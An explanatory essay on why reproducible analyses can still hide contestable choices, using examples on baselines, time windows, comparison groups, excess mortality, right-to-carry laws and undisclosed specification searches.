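# How reproducible analyses can hide contestable choices

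## What rerunning an analysis checks

Many published studies now come with a replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions needed to rerun the analysis. If another person runs the same code on the same data and gets the same numbers, the analysis is reproducible. Researchers have promoted sharing data and code since the early 1990s, and a growing number of journals require it.

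Suppose researchers report that a new bus route saves commuters four minutes a trip. A sceptical reader downloads their data and code, runs the script, gets the paper's figure of 4.0 and trusts the conclusion more. Some extra trust is reasonable, since the researchers could have made the number up or copied it wrongly, and evidently did not. But the script would print 4.0 just as reliably if they had thrown out the trips that made the new route look slow, so it is not obvious how much a working script should raise confidence in a conclusion.

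### Same data, same analysis

The Turing Way, an open handbook, sorts research results by whether the data and the analysis are each the same as in the original study.

| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | Reproducible | Robust |
| **Different data** | Replicable | Generalisable |

A rerun fills only the top left cell. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, describe a case that went much further. In the mid-1990s two large studies, the Six Cities study and the American Cancer Society study, linked differences in air pollution between cities to differences in death rates. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cited them in revising its air standards, critics demanded the data, which contained personal information about the subjects. The Health Effects Institute acted as a trusted third party and recruited a team, led from the University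 of Ottawa, to examine the original files.

The team first recomputed the published results. For Six Cities the original relative risk of death was 1.26 (a death rate 26 percent higher where the air was dirtier), and the team got 1.28. For the other study the team got 1.18, and the original investigators had 1.17. The findings were therefore closely reproducible. Then the team tried analyses that the original investigators had not. It added new variables and allowed for geographical patterns in pollution and mortality, which mean that cities are not independent. Allowing for those patterns shrank the estimates somewhat but overturned no major conclusion, which is evidence that the findings were robust. Scores of later studies have largely come to similar conclusions, which is evidence that the findings were replicable. The additional analyses were much more informative than the matching numbers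 alone, from which, as Peng and Hicks concede, one could argue that little was learned.

These words are used inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery, which puts "Results Reproduced" badges on papers, swapped its meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in August 2020, so the same badge means different things on a 2019 paper and a 2021 paper, according to the tutorial *Foundations*. The meaning of "robust" also varies. The Turing Way's example is an analysis written in the programming language R and again in Python, which mainly tests whether the software matters. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses a wider definition, under which a result is robust if its conclusion holds under "justifiable alternative analyses" of the same question and data. The Center adds that a successful reproduction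 does not by itself imply a successful replication.

### What a matching number rules out

A successful rerun settles some real worries. Readers normally have to trust that the sample size in the text matches the data file and that the researchers ran the model they describe. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping among the reasons published numbers fail to reproduce. If a rerun reproduces the bus study's 4.0, then nobody invented or miscopied the figure, and no step between the data file and the paper is missing.

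Missing steps are common. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2021), Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recompute the results of 25 psychology articles whose data anyone could download. Where they failed, the main cause was unclear reporting of the analysis. Many statistical methods have settings that can change the result dramatically, and the order of the processing steps can matter too. Code records all of these details, which a prose description rarely does.

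Bugs are trickier, because rerunning a shared script also reruns any bugs in it. Poldrack's *Why better code can lead to better science* gives the extreme case of a program that outputs zeros whatever data it receives, so its results are perfectly reproducible but wrong. Something similar happened in cancer research. In 2006 Potti and colleagues published a study, since retracted, claiming that genomic signatures could predict who would respond well to chemotherapy. Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang could not reproduce the findings until they deliberately inserted errors into their own code, which showed that the published analysis was wrong.

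A rerun also starts at the data file, so if someone made up the rows, the script will process them like any others. Peng and Hicks note that someone who runs a script without reading it learns only that the code produces what its authors claim it produces. Much of the value of a replication package comes from letting readers inspect the files.

### What it leaves untouched

Peng (2015) describes a re-examination of a famous economics paper. Reinhart and Rogoff had argued that economic growth suffers once public debt passes a certain threshold, and advocates of austerity relied on the finding. Herndon, Ash and Pollin found that a spreadsheet mistake had accidentally dropped a few countries. People usually remember that mistake, but Peng considers the original analysis's unusual weighting of the data a much more serious problem, because it produced the threshold. With a more standard weighting,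 the relationship between debt and growth was smoother. Rerunning the original spreadsheet would have reproduced the threshold every time, and restoring the missing countries would not have changed the choice of weighting.

Rerunning an analysis does not reveal most of the problems a conclusion can have. In *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, Leek and Peng (2015) name confounding (an omitted factor that drives both the supposed cause and the effect), poor study design and missing data as problems that a reproducible analysis can still have. Miske and colleagues also say that reproducibility does not mean a finding is correct. For example, the result may not hold under reasonable alternative analyses, or the researchers may have run many analyses and reported the positive ones.

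In the bus study, a choice that looks harmless can do this. Suppose the researchers timed five trips on each route. The old route took 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 minutes, and the new one took 35, 36, 36, 37 and 71. A burst water main had closed the road on the day of the 71-minute trip.

Whether to count that trip is a *fork*, a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. (The name echoes "garden of forking paths", Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's phrase for data analysis in which researchers make innocent-seeming choices after seeing the data.) One can argue for dropping the trip because a burst pipe has nothing to do with the merits of a bus route, or for keeping it because commuters did sit on that bus for 71 minutes and roads do close. Whether to compare the routes by the mean or by the median, the middle value, is another fork.

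A *specification* is one complete path through the forks, and it yields one estimate. "Drop the 71-minute trip and compare means" is a specification. With two forks of two options each, the bus study has four:

| | Compare means | Compare medians |
|---|---|---|
| **Drop the 71-minute trip** | 4 minutes faster | 4 minutes faster |
| **Keep it** | 3 minutes slower | 4 minutes faster |

All four analyses are reproducible. A reader who runs the published script sees one cell of this table and can't tell from the output that another cell has the opposite sign. Real analyses involve many more choices, and ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 specifications. Some researchers now run every defensible combination and report all the results, which is called multiverse analysis.

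Which of the four cells matters depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, stated before anyone chooses a method. It doesn't depend on three of the four cells showing the new route as faster. If the estimand is "minutes saved on a trip when the road is open", dropping the 71-minute trip is justified. If it is "average minutes saved per trip over a year, closures included", the only cell that estimates the right quantity is the one that doesn't show the new route as faster, though five trips are far too few to estimate how often roads close. The phrase "the new route saves time" could describe either estimand. Stating the estimand settles some of the analysis choices but not others, and a script can run without errors even if nobody has stated it.

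Many papers use the *p-value* to measure how surprising a result is. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. For example, someone who suspects that a coin favours heads might toss it ten times and get nine heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.01. But if they did several runs of ten tosses and showed only the best, the analysis was not fixed in advance and 0.01 is no longer correct. A rerun will not reveal this, because the file contains only the run they showed, and the rerun correctly computes 0.01 from it.

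Even deciding whether a rerun has succeeded takes some judgement. Miske and colleagues call a claim precisely reproduced when every statistic matches, which held for about half the papers they could test. They call it approximately reproduced when the statistics fall within 15 percent of the originals and p-values within 0.05. That tolerance is sensible for most purposes, but it would accept a published p-value of 0.03 that became 0.07 on the rerun, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

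### How shared code became a mark of credibility

Code sharing began as a convenience for the people doing the work. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford kept losing time to analyses it could no longer repeat, so in the early 1990s it reorganised its research to let a single command regenerate every figure in a dissertation. Claerbout wrote that the greatest beneficiary often seemed to be the original author, and he listed the general public last. In 1995 Jonathan Buckheit and David Donoho brought the idea to statisticians, along with a software package called WaveLab. People still quote their line that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", while the scholarship itself is the software and the instructions that generated the figures.

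Claerbout distributed his materials on CD-ROM. Once the internet let anyone download a package, reproducibility also became a way to check other people's work. In *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility*, Hornung, Németh and colleagues (2026) compare shared code and data to a mathematical proof. No mathematician would publish a theorem without its proof, they argue, so no empirical researcher should publish a table without the code and data that produced it. This is a persuasive argument for openness, but it can mislead readers about how much a rerun establishes. Checking a proof checks the theorem itself, whereas rerunning a script checks how the data file leads to the number 4.0, not whether the new bus route saves time.

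Journals gradually turned the norm into policy. Among the 62 social and behavioural science journals that Miske and colleagues tracked, 27.4 percent required authors to share data in 2018 and 51.6 percent did by mid-2025. Over the same period, the share requiring code rose from 22.6 to 46.8 percent, and the share checking reproducibility themselves before publication rose from 3.2 to 19.4 percent. Of the nine journals that Hornung and colleagues chose for their established policies, only five arrange an independent check.

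Badges were a gentler approach. From January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* printed a badge at the top of articles whose authors had put their data in an open repository. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, found that the share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3 percent to 23 percent, with no such rise at four comparison journals without badges. But authors could earn a badge without anyone rerunning their analysis. Crüwell and colleagues (2023), in *What's in a Badge?*, examined 14 badged articles from one issue and found that only six came with any code and only one reproduced exactly. The journal has since stopped offering badges. The Association for Psychological Science's *Psychological Science Submission Guidelines* require authors who submit from January 2024 onwards to share data and materials unless the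 editors grant an exemption.

Readers respond to such signals. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* reports three experiments in which student teachers, social scientists and members of the public saw badges awarded, badges withheld or no badges. The badges shifted trust in the expected direction, with one exception in the public sample. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) found in two German samples that open science practices raised public trust, though less consistently in their experiment than in their survey.

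Some of that trust may be deserved apart from the rerun, because researchers who know that strangers will read their code may take more care with it. Hornung and colleagues argue that they do, and that sharing therefore signals confidence in one's work. Peng and Hicks are doubtful, finding little evidence that a sharing requirement improves the analysis. They point to the chemotherapy study, whose investigators knew about many of the errors but regarded them as "differences of opinion". Requiring them to publish the code would not have changed their minds. Peng (2015), in *Is Reproducibility as Effective as Disclosure?*, adds that reproducibility comes at the end of the research process, when the poor analysis already exists.

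This objection applies more strongly to forks than to errors. Researchers who fear exposure have a reason to look for bugs before they post a script. They have much less reason to reconsider dropping the 71-minute trip, because that choice isn't a bug and they could defend it if asked.

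## How baselines, time windows and comparison groups decide a result

To say that something went up or down, an analyst needs a *baseline*, a reference level or period to compare it with. In the bus study the baseline was the old route, and the awkward choice was whether to count one trip. In studies of policy, disease or climate, the choice of baseline is itself often contestable, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have to estimate it from other years or places, and there is usually more than one way to do that.

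### A constructed example

Here is a constructed example, with invented numbers. A city records 120, 110, 100, 90 and 80 burglaries in five successive years. Then a policy starts, and the next five years bring 78, 76, 74, 72 and 70. A short script can report how much burglary changed:

```
before   = [120, 110, 100, 90, 80]
after    = [78, 76, 74, 72, 70]

expected = mean(before)        # <-- this line decides the answer
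actual   = mean(after)

print((actual - expected) / expected)
```

The script prints -0.26, a 26 percent fall. If the analyst instead set `expected` to 80, the count in the last year before the policy, it would print -0.075, a 7.5 percent fall. Burglaries were already falling by 10 a year, so the analyst could also extend that trend to 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. Those figures average 50, and the script would then print 0.48, or 48 percent more burglaries than expected.

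All three versions compare the city with its own past. To conclude that the policy caused any change, a step called *causal attribution*, the analyst must also assume that nothing else that affects burglary changed when the policy began. A new police chief or a nationwide drop in burglary could have produced the same ten numbers. Researchers therefore often add a comparison group, meaning people or places that the policy did not reach but that the other influences presumably did.

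Suppose City A had no such policy, and its burglaries averaged 100 a year over the first five years and 80 over the second five. Its drop of 20 is an estimate of how much burglaries would have fallen in the policy city without the policy. The policy city's average fell by 26, from 100 to 74, so the estimated effect of the policy is 6 fewer burglaries a year. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. If the analyst instead picks City B, where the average fell from 100 to 60, the same calculation suggests that the policy added 14 burglaries a year.

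| How the analyst sets `expected` | Expected | Actual | Result | What the analyst supposes would have happened without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year average | 100 | 74 | 26% fall | Burglaries return to their earlier average |
| Last year before the policy | 80 | 74 | 7.5% fall | Burglaries stay where they were |
| Earlier trend, continued | 50 | 74 | 48% excess | Burglaries keep falling by 10 a year |
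| Comparison with City A | 80 | 74 | 6 fewer a year | Burglaries fall by 20, as in City A |
| Comparison with City B | 60 | 74 | 14 more a year | Burglaries fall by 40, as in City B |

Each version is a few lines of code that run without error, but they are not equally good. The five-year average is the worst choice for this city. Burglaries had fallen every year, so using the average assumes that without the policy they would have jumped from 80 back to about 100. If the first five counts had come in the order 90, 120, 80, 110, 100, with no clear trend, the average would have been a sensible baseline, and the script would have printed the same number.

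The last-year baseline depends on a single count, which is risky because cities often adopt policies after an unusually bad year, when the count would probably have come down anyway. That is less of a worry here because 80 was the lowest count so far. Continuing the trend accounts for the earlier fall, but a straight line reaches zero burglaries in the eighth year of the policy, so that trend can't continue for long. If burglaries had kept falling by a constant percentage, a little under 10 percent a year, they would have averaged about 60 and the excess would be about 24 percent.

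The decline clearly slowed, from 10 a year to 2 a year, at about the time the policy started. That counts somewhat against the policy, though the city may have run out of burglaries that were easy to prevent. An analyst who reports only a "26 percent fall" leaves out the slowdown and its possible explanations.

### The start year of a temperature trend

Climate scientists have argued at length over the choice of time window. Risbey and colleagues (2018) note that more than two hundred climate articles discussed a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming, usually by comparing the temperature trend over a decade or two with the trend in some other period. Many claims of a pause rest on a trend that starts in 1998, which was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures. A trend line that begins at a peak will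 tend to look flatter than one that begins a few years earlier.

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined a more careful version of this claim. Fyfe and colleagues had claimed in 2016 that the surface warmed significantly more slowly from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. The measured trend did slow, from 0.017°C to 0.003°C a year in HadCRUT4, a widely used British temperature record, and from 0.017°C to 0.007°C a year in NASA's record, GISTEMP. The dispute was over whether the underlying rate of warming had changed or the difference was just year-to-year noise.

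If someone had drawn a single 14-year period at random, and the underlying warming had never changed, the chance of a trend as low as that of 2001–2014 would have been under 2 percent in HadCRUT4 and under 10 percent in GISTEMP. Researchers singled out 2001–2014 because its trend was low, so these probabilities overstate the evidence for a slowdown.

Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore calculated how often steady warming would produce at least one stretch like that. They generated 10,000 artificial temperature series, each 43 years long like the real record from 1972 to 2014. Every series had the same underlying trend as 1972–2000, plus random noise of the size seen in those years. They then counted the series that contained any 14-year period with a trend as low as the real one. The share was 31 percent for HadCRUT4 and 73 percent for GISTEMP. For another alleged slowdown, 2000–2012, 96 percent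 of the GISTEMP simulations had a 13-year period at least as slow.

The 2 percent and the 31 percent are both calculated correctly, but only the 31 percent suits a window that someone picked for its low trend. Even that figure is probably too low, because Rahmstorf and colleagues treated the 14-year length as fixed, although someone also chose it after seeing the data.

Some analysts made another choice that also favoured a slowdown. They fitted one line to the years before 2001 and a separate line to the years after, without requiring the two to meet. This lets global temperature jump from one year to the next, which is physically doubtful and gives the model extra freedom to fit the data. A test that accounts for this freedom gives a p-value of about 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.3 for the record kept by the US agency NOAA. When Rahmstorf and colleagues made the two lines meet, none of the five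 records they used reached even 80 percent confidence that the trend had changed in 2001.

The choice of temperature record also mattered. HadCRUT4 averages only the parts of the world that have data, which leaves a large gap in the Arctic, where warming has recently run two to three times faster than the global rate. If the aim is to estimate the average temperature of the whole planet, this gap will make the record understate the recent trend. That is a good reason to prefer a record that fills the gap, and analysts could have given it before knowing which record would show a slowdown.

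The 1972 start of the baseline is also easier to defend than a 1998 start because an earlier statistical search for turning points, covering the whole record, had dated the beginning of the current warming phase to about 1972. By contrast, an analyst who hunts for extreme windows can find them in either direction. Rahmstorf and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Lewandowsky and colleagues looked at every 15-year trend between 1970 and 2014. The trend furthest from the norm was the unusually *fast* warming from 1992 to 2006. That window starts just after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which temporarily cooled the planet.

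In March 2026 Foster and Rahmstorf, who wrote the 2017 paper with a third author, published a claim in the other direction. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* reports that warming sped up in about 2013 or 2014. Their method searches the data for the date of the change. Having learned from the earlier dispute, they used simulations to make the test stricter to allow for that search. With unadjusted temperature data, the result fell short of 95 percent confidence. After they subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun, it passed 99 percent in all five records they used.

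So the finding depends on the subtraction. Scientists measure these three influences independently of global temperature and have good physical reasons to expect each to affect it, so removing them is much easier to defend than picking a start year by eye. The remaining doubt is about how well the subtraction works. In *How robust is our accelerometer*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but points out that nobody can remove El Niño perfectly and that the significance tests omit the resulting uncertainty. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that the removal is imperfect and may leave some of El Niño's effect in 2023 and 2024. Without those two years, only two of the five records still reach 95 percent confidence.

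The current rate of warming is even less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted two models, a smooth curve and a line with one bend. The curve gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade, depending on the record, and the bent line gives 0.34 to 0.42°C. They say both estimates cannot be right, and they favour the bent line because simple trends over moving ten-year windows agree with it much better.

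### The reference period for pandemic deaths

Excess mortality is the number of deaths that occurred minus the number that would have occurred without the pandemic. Many researchers regard it as the best way to compare COVID-19 death tolls across countries, because it doesn't depend on how many people a country tested or on what doctors wrote on death certificates. But researchers have to estimate the second number from deaths in earlier years.

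In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) calculated excess mortality in 2020 for 26 countries and regions using different methods. They tried three reference periods, 2010–19, 2015–19 and 2017–19, accounting for the trend in mortality each time. Changing the period moved the estimates by 0.1 to 55 deaths per 100,000 people. In Lithuania, switching from 2010–19 to 2015–19 moved the estimate by 54.

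Many early studies used 2015–19 as the reference period, a choice that was arbitrary according to Nepomuceno and colleagues. Europe had a severe influenza epidemic in 2015, so including that year raises expected deaths and makes the pandemic look milder. An analyst could reasonably include or exclude 2015. Bad flu seasons are normal, and 2020 might have had one. But 2015 makes up a fifth of the reference period, and such years may be rarer than one in five.

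A longer reference period does not always change the result in the same direction, so readers cannot assume a direction and correct for it. In most of the 26 countries, the longer period gave lower excess mortality. But in *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 2020 to 2022, a ten-year reference period gave higher excess mortality than a five-year one in all four countries. The likely reason is what happened in each country just before the pandemic, including a severe flu season in Denmark in 2017/18 and unusually low mortality in Denmark and Sweden in 2019. With a longer period, one odd year has less influence on the estimated trend. Nepomuceno and colleagues recommend using enough years to show a stable and clear trend, which may mean different lengths in different countries.

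Whether to allow for a trend made a bigger difference than the number of reference years. The simplest method takes the average of those years, as the first version of the burglary script did. Once Nepomuceno and colleagues adjusted for the population's ages, this method gave lower excess mortality than the methods with a trend in every country. If death rates have been falling, their average over several years is higher than the rate to expect next. Using that average makes the pandemic look less deadly, as it makes the policy look better in the constructed city. For Lithuania, the plain average gave an excess nearly four times smaller, a difference of about 130 deaths per 100,000. Allowing for the trend moved the country from eleventh to first in the ranking of excess mortality.

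The three methods that included a trend gave similar results, so the disagreement came mainly from the plain average. The case against the plain average is clear because it ignores an obvious trend in the earlier data, and Nepomuceno and colleagues advise against using it.

Crude and age-adjusted death rates each answer a legitimate question. A crude rate is deaths divided by population, and it describes the loss a country suffered. An age-adjusted rate shows what the loss would have been if the country had a standard mix of ages. The choice matters for Italy because it has one of the oldest populations in the world, and COVID-19 mostly killed older people. With crude rates and an allowance for the trend, Italy had the highest excess mortality of the 26 countries. With age-adjusted rates, its figure was about 45 deaths per 100,000 lower. The crude figure may be useful for planning Italy's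 hospitals or pensions, but it is not suitable for judging whether Italy handled the pandemic worse than a younger country, because the comparison would partly measure age.

Some analytic choices hardly affect the result. Using monthly instead of weekly death counts changed the yearly estimates by no more than about 3.5 deaths per 100,000. Rankings of countries were also fairly stable as long as the method allowed for a trend. In *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022) tried all possible reference periods for 33 countries and likewise found that the ranking mostly held, although the size of the excess varied a lot.

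### Comparison groups and right-to-carry laws

Most US states now have right-to-carry laws, which make it easy to carry a concealed handgun in public. Under a "shall-issue" law, officials must give a permit to almost anyone who asks, and under "permitless carry", nobody needs a permit. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether these laws raise or lower crime.

Comparing a state's crime before and after its law would show little about the law's effect, because crime rose and fell nationwide over these decades. Researchers therefore compare the change in crime in states that adopted a law with the change in states that had not. In 1997 John Lott and David Mustard used this difference-in-differences design and concluded that shall-issue laws reduced crime. Other scholars soon reached different conclusions.

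A difference-in-differences estimate depends on the *parallel trends* assumption. Here, that means crime in the adopting states would have changed by the same amount as in the comparison states if the law had not passed, perhaps after allowing for factors such as unemployment and policing. Nobody can observe whether this is true, but the years before the law provide a partial check. City A's average of 100 burglaries could have come from five years at 100 or from a fall from 120 to 80. If burglaries were flat, City A was on a different path from the policy city before the policy started, and there is little reason to trust it as a guide to what would have happened in the policy city without the policy.

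Lott and Mustard's model fails this check. According to *Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide* (Bondy, Cai and Donohue, 2023), a later analysis with that model showed firearm homicide falling *before* states adopted the laws, and the decline ended abruptly when they did. This resembles the burglary example. A model that compares the average before with the average after can credit the law with a decline that happened earlier. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017) used a model that satisfies the parallel trends check and found that the laws increased violent crime. They also tried synthetic control, which compares the adopting state with a weighted mix of states whose combined earlier crime rates track its own. By that method, violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher ten years after a state adopted the law.

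In 2022 Carlisle Moody and Lott published a new analysis of homicide from 1970 to 2014, with different controls, and made their data and code public. Bondy and colleagues reran it and found one substantial error, of a kind that reruns are good at catching. The paper gave the coefficient for permitless carry as −15.85, but the output file had −10.54. After they corrected this and a few trivial mistakes, the results were almost identical to the published ones. Permitless carry appeared to reduce homicide by about 10 percent, and shall-issue laws appeared to reduce it by 5 to 6 percent. Both results were statistically significant.

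Bondy and colleagues then looked at the model's estimates year by year. The estimates already showed a 35 percent drop in murders two years before states adopted permitless carry, so the law cannot have caused that drop. The data were also thin. Only 18 of the 2,249 state-years (one state in one year) had permitless carry, and 11 of those were Alaska. One of the largest estimated drops came from Alaska alone, where murders went from 43 one year to 27 the next. To see how easily chance could produce such results, Bondy and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times, each time treating three randomly chosen states without permitless carry as though they had adopted it. In 365 of those runs, the imaginary law had a larger apparent effect than the real one had in Moody and Lott's main model. That amounts to a p-value of about 0.37, whereas Moody and Lott had reported one below 0.01.

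The shall-issue result was based on far more data, but it loses statistical significance if an analyst removes two state-years, North Dakota in 1994 and South Dakota in 1992. North Dakota had one murder in 1994, down from 11 the year before. South Dakota had four in 1992, compared with 12 the year before and 24 the year after. The estimates also vary with the start year. For states that adopted shall-issue laws later, the estimated effect on homicide was about −5 percent with data starting in 1970, +1 percent with data starting in 1991 and +3 percent with data starting in 2000. None of these is significant at the 5 percent level. Moody and Lott say the estimate changed because these states issued fewer new permits, so the laws had less effect.

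The Dakota murder counts are real data, and it would be wrong to keep or drop them because of how they affect the result. The problem is that the model uses the logarithm of the homicide rate and weights every state equally, so a fall from 11 murders to one in North Dakota counts as an enormous change. Bondy and colleagues say that the standard approach is to weight states by population. When they did, they found no significant effect of either kind of law on homicide. This choice is harder to settle than the others, though. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) systematically compared models of right-to-carry laws and found little support for population weights. They also found that the estimated effects varied substantially with the assumptions, and they urged caution about relying on any one model.

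Charles Manski and John Pepper proposed a method for cases where nobody can be sure that trends are parallel. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates* (2018), instead of assuming that two places would have changed by exactly the same amount without the policy, they set a limit on how much the changes could have differed. Take the comparison with City A, which gave a policy effect of −6. If the policy city's change without the policy could have differed from City A's by up to 5 burglaries a year in either direction, the effect is between −11 and −1, and the policy helped. If the difference could have been as large as 10, the effect is between −16 and +4, and the policy could have helped or hurt. Readers can then argue about whether 5 or 10 is more realistic, and they may have relevant knowledge.

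Manski and Pepper applied this approach to Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Under the assumptions they thought worth considering, right-to-carry laws increased some crimes and decreased others, and for some crimes the effect changed over time. The same reasoning further weakens Moody and Lott's results. Bondy and colleagues note that departures from parallel trends in the years before adoption were often larger than the estimated effect of the laws. A departure of typical size after adoption could therefore turn an apparent fall in homicide into a rise.

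Even so, the evidence on right-to-carry laws is not evenly balanced. Donohue co-wrote two of the critical papers and has a long-standing position in the debate, but the research organisation RAND reviewed the whole literature and concluded in 2023, with its highest evidence rating, that the laws increase both total and firearm homicides. The evidence on permitless carry is much weaker, because most states that adopted it did so after Moody and Lott's data end.

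## Why an undisclosed search weakens a result that reproduces

In the argument over right-to-carry laws, critics could see the model and changed one choice at a time. Readers are worse off when an analyst tries many specifications in private and publishes one. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists routinely did this, fitting "perhaps thousands" of statistical models and reporting the one or several they found pleasing. He granted that they often meant well, but argued that the search "invalidates the traditional theories of inference".

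Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. A regression of murder rates in 44 US states in 1950 on every available variable suggested that each execution prevented 13 murders, give or take about 7. Leamer then imagined researchers who disagreed about which variables they could leave out. One who insisted on the punishment and economic variables but treated the social ones as optional could get estimates from 10 to 16 murders prevented. Another, who insisted only on the economic variables, could get anything from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused. Someone who saw only one of these estimates could not tell how much it depended on the choice of variables.

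Leamer wanted researchers to report the whole range of conclusions that their assumptions allowed. Other economists objected in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that deciding which variables count as optional is as arbitrary as choosing which regressions to report. Angrist and Pischke later argued that Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the solution, according to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*.

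### Four common freedoms

Leamer did not measure how much a search distorts a p-value, but Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) did in *False-Positive Psychology*. When there is no effect, a planned test at the usual threshold gives a significant result, called a false positive, 5 percent of the time. The three psychologists calculated how that rate changes when the analyst keeps open some choices, which they called researcher degrees of freedom.

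They simulated experiments with no real effect, usually with 20 people in each of two groups. They analysed each experiment in several ways and recorded whether at least one analysis gave p < 0.05. Each rate below comes from 15,000 simulated experiments.

| Freedom | What the imaginary researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run one planned test | 5% |
| Outcomes | Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
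| Sample size | Test after 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 more per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Gender | Ignore gender, adjust for it, or ask whether the effect differs between men and women | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three versions of the experiment and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | Any combination of the above | 60.7% |

Each freedom alone gives the researcher only a few extra chances at a significant result, but the researcher can combine every way of picking the outcome with every way of handling gender and every pair of conditions. The first two freedoms together produced a significant result in 14.4 percent of the experiments, and adding gender raised that to 30.9 percent. With all four freedoms, 21.5 percent of the experiments still met the stricter threshold of p < 0.01.

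Many researchers thought it was harmless to look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, and in one survey about 70 percent of behavioural scientists admitted to doing it. In a simulation, a researcher who started with 10 people per group and retested after each addition, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22 percent of the time.

To show that this also happens with real participants, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with an impossible conclusion. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). Every number was true, but the first write-up omitted that there had been 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. It also omitted that the researchers had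 checked the results after roughly every ten participants and had collected ten other measures, including each student's answer to the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

The 61 percent figure applies when there is no effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many articles have cited it to suggest that a high share of published findings are false. The figure does not estimate that share, which also depends on how often researchers test real effects and how hard they search.

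### Choices that depend on the data

Many researchers can truthfully say that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this is not enough to make a p-value valid. A p-value is a probability over all the datasets that chance could have produced, so it depends on how the researcher would have analyzed datasets that never occurred.

In their notation, y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, such as whom to exclude. A pre-specified test is T(y; φ). When the researcher makes these choices after looking at the data, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)), because φ now depends on y. The researcher may run only one test, but some of the other datasets that might have occurred would have led to a different one.

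One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken accept Beall and Tracy's statement that they set out to test one specific hypothesis. But a difference only for pink, or only for red, would also have supported the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Either rule would have seemed the obvious choice to a researcher whose data suited it.

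Gelman and Loken admit that criticising people for analyses they never ran is somewhat paradoxical, but they argue that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that did not occur. When nobody wrote the plan down beforehand, they find it implausible that researchers would have run exactly the same analysis whatever the data looked like. They have more sympathy for researchers who say that the analysis did follow the data, because a paper should report what the researchers found. That is a good reason to publish the pattern, but its p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

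The problem is much smaller when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, because a flexible analysis has less noise to pick up. Gelman and Loken are mainly concerned with small studies of subtle effects.

### The same point in symbols

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) states the distinction formally. When there is no effect, a valid p-value for an analysis fixed in advance satisfies the first line below. The second line, where the bar means "given that", need not hold.

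```
Pr(p ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05
Pr(p ≤ 0.05 | analyst chose this analysis after seeing the data) ≤ 0.05
```

They illustrate it with an analyst who is studying whether a higher minimum wage changed employment and could look at teenagers or adults. Suppose the wage rise affected neither group, and a test on either group alone would give a false positive 5 percent of the time. The analyst plots both groups, sees that employment moved more among teenagers, and tests only teenagers.

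If the two groups are independent and equally well measured, the group that moved more also has the smaller p-value. The analyst therefore gets a false positive whenever either group would have given one. Both p-values exceed 0.05 with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the false-positive rate is 9.75 percent, even though the analyst ran one test correctly and the script contains only that test.

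The same false-positive rate can arise under a looser rule than "take the better one". Gunsilius and colleagues work through a case in which the analyst reports the first analysis with probability 1 − p and otherwise switches to another. The analyst nearly always keeps the first analysis when p = 0.02, and keeps it 40 percent of the time when p = 0.6. Among the cases where the analyst reports the first analysis, the false-positive rate is again 9.75 percent.

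A reader who knew that rule could correct for it by replacing p with 2p − p², which turns a reported 0.03 into 0.059. Statisticians have also developed corrections for more complicated rules. But a replication package seldom documents the rule its author used to choose the analysis.

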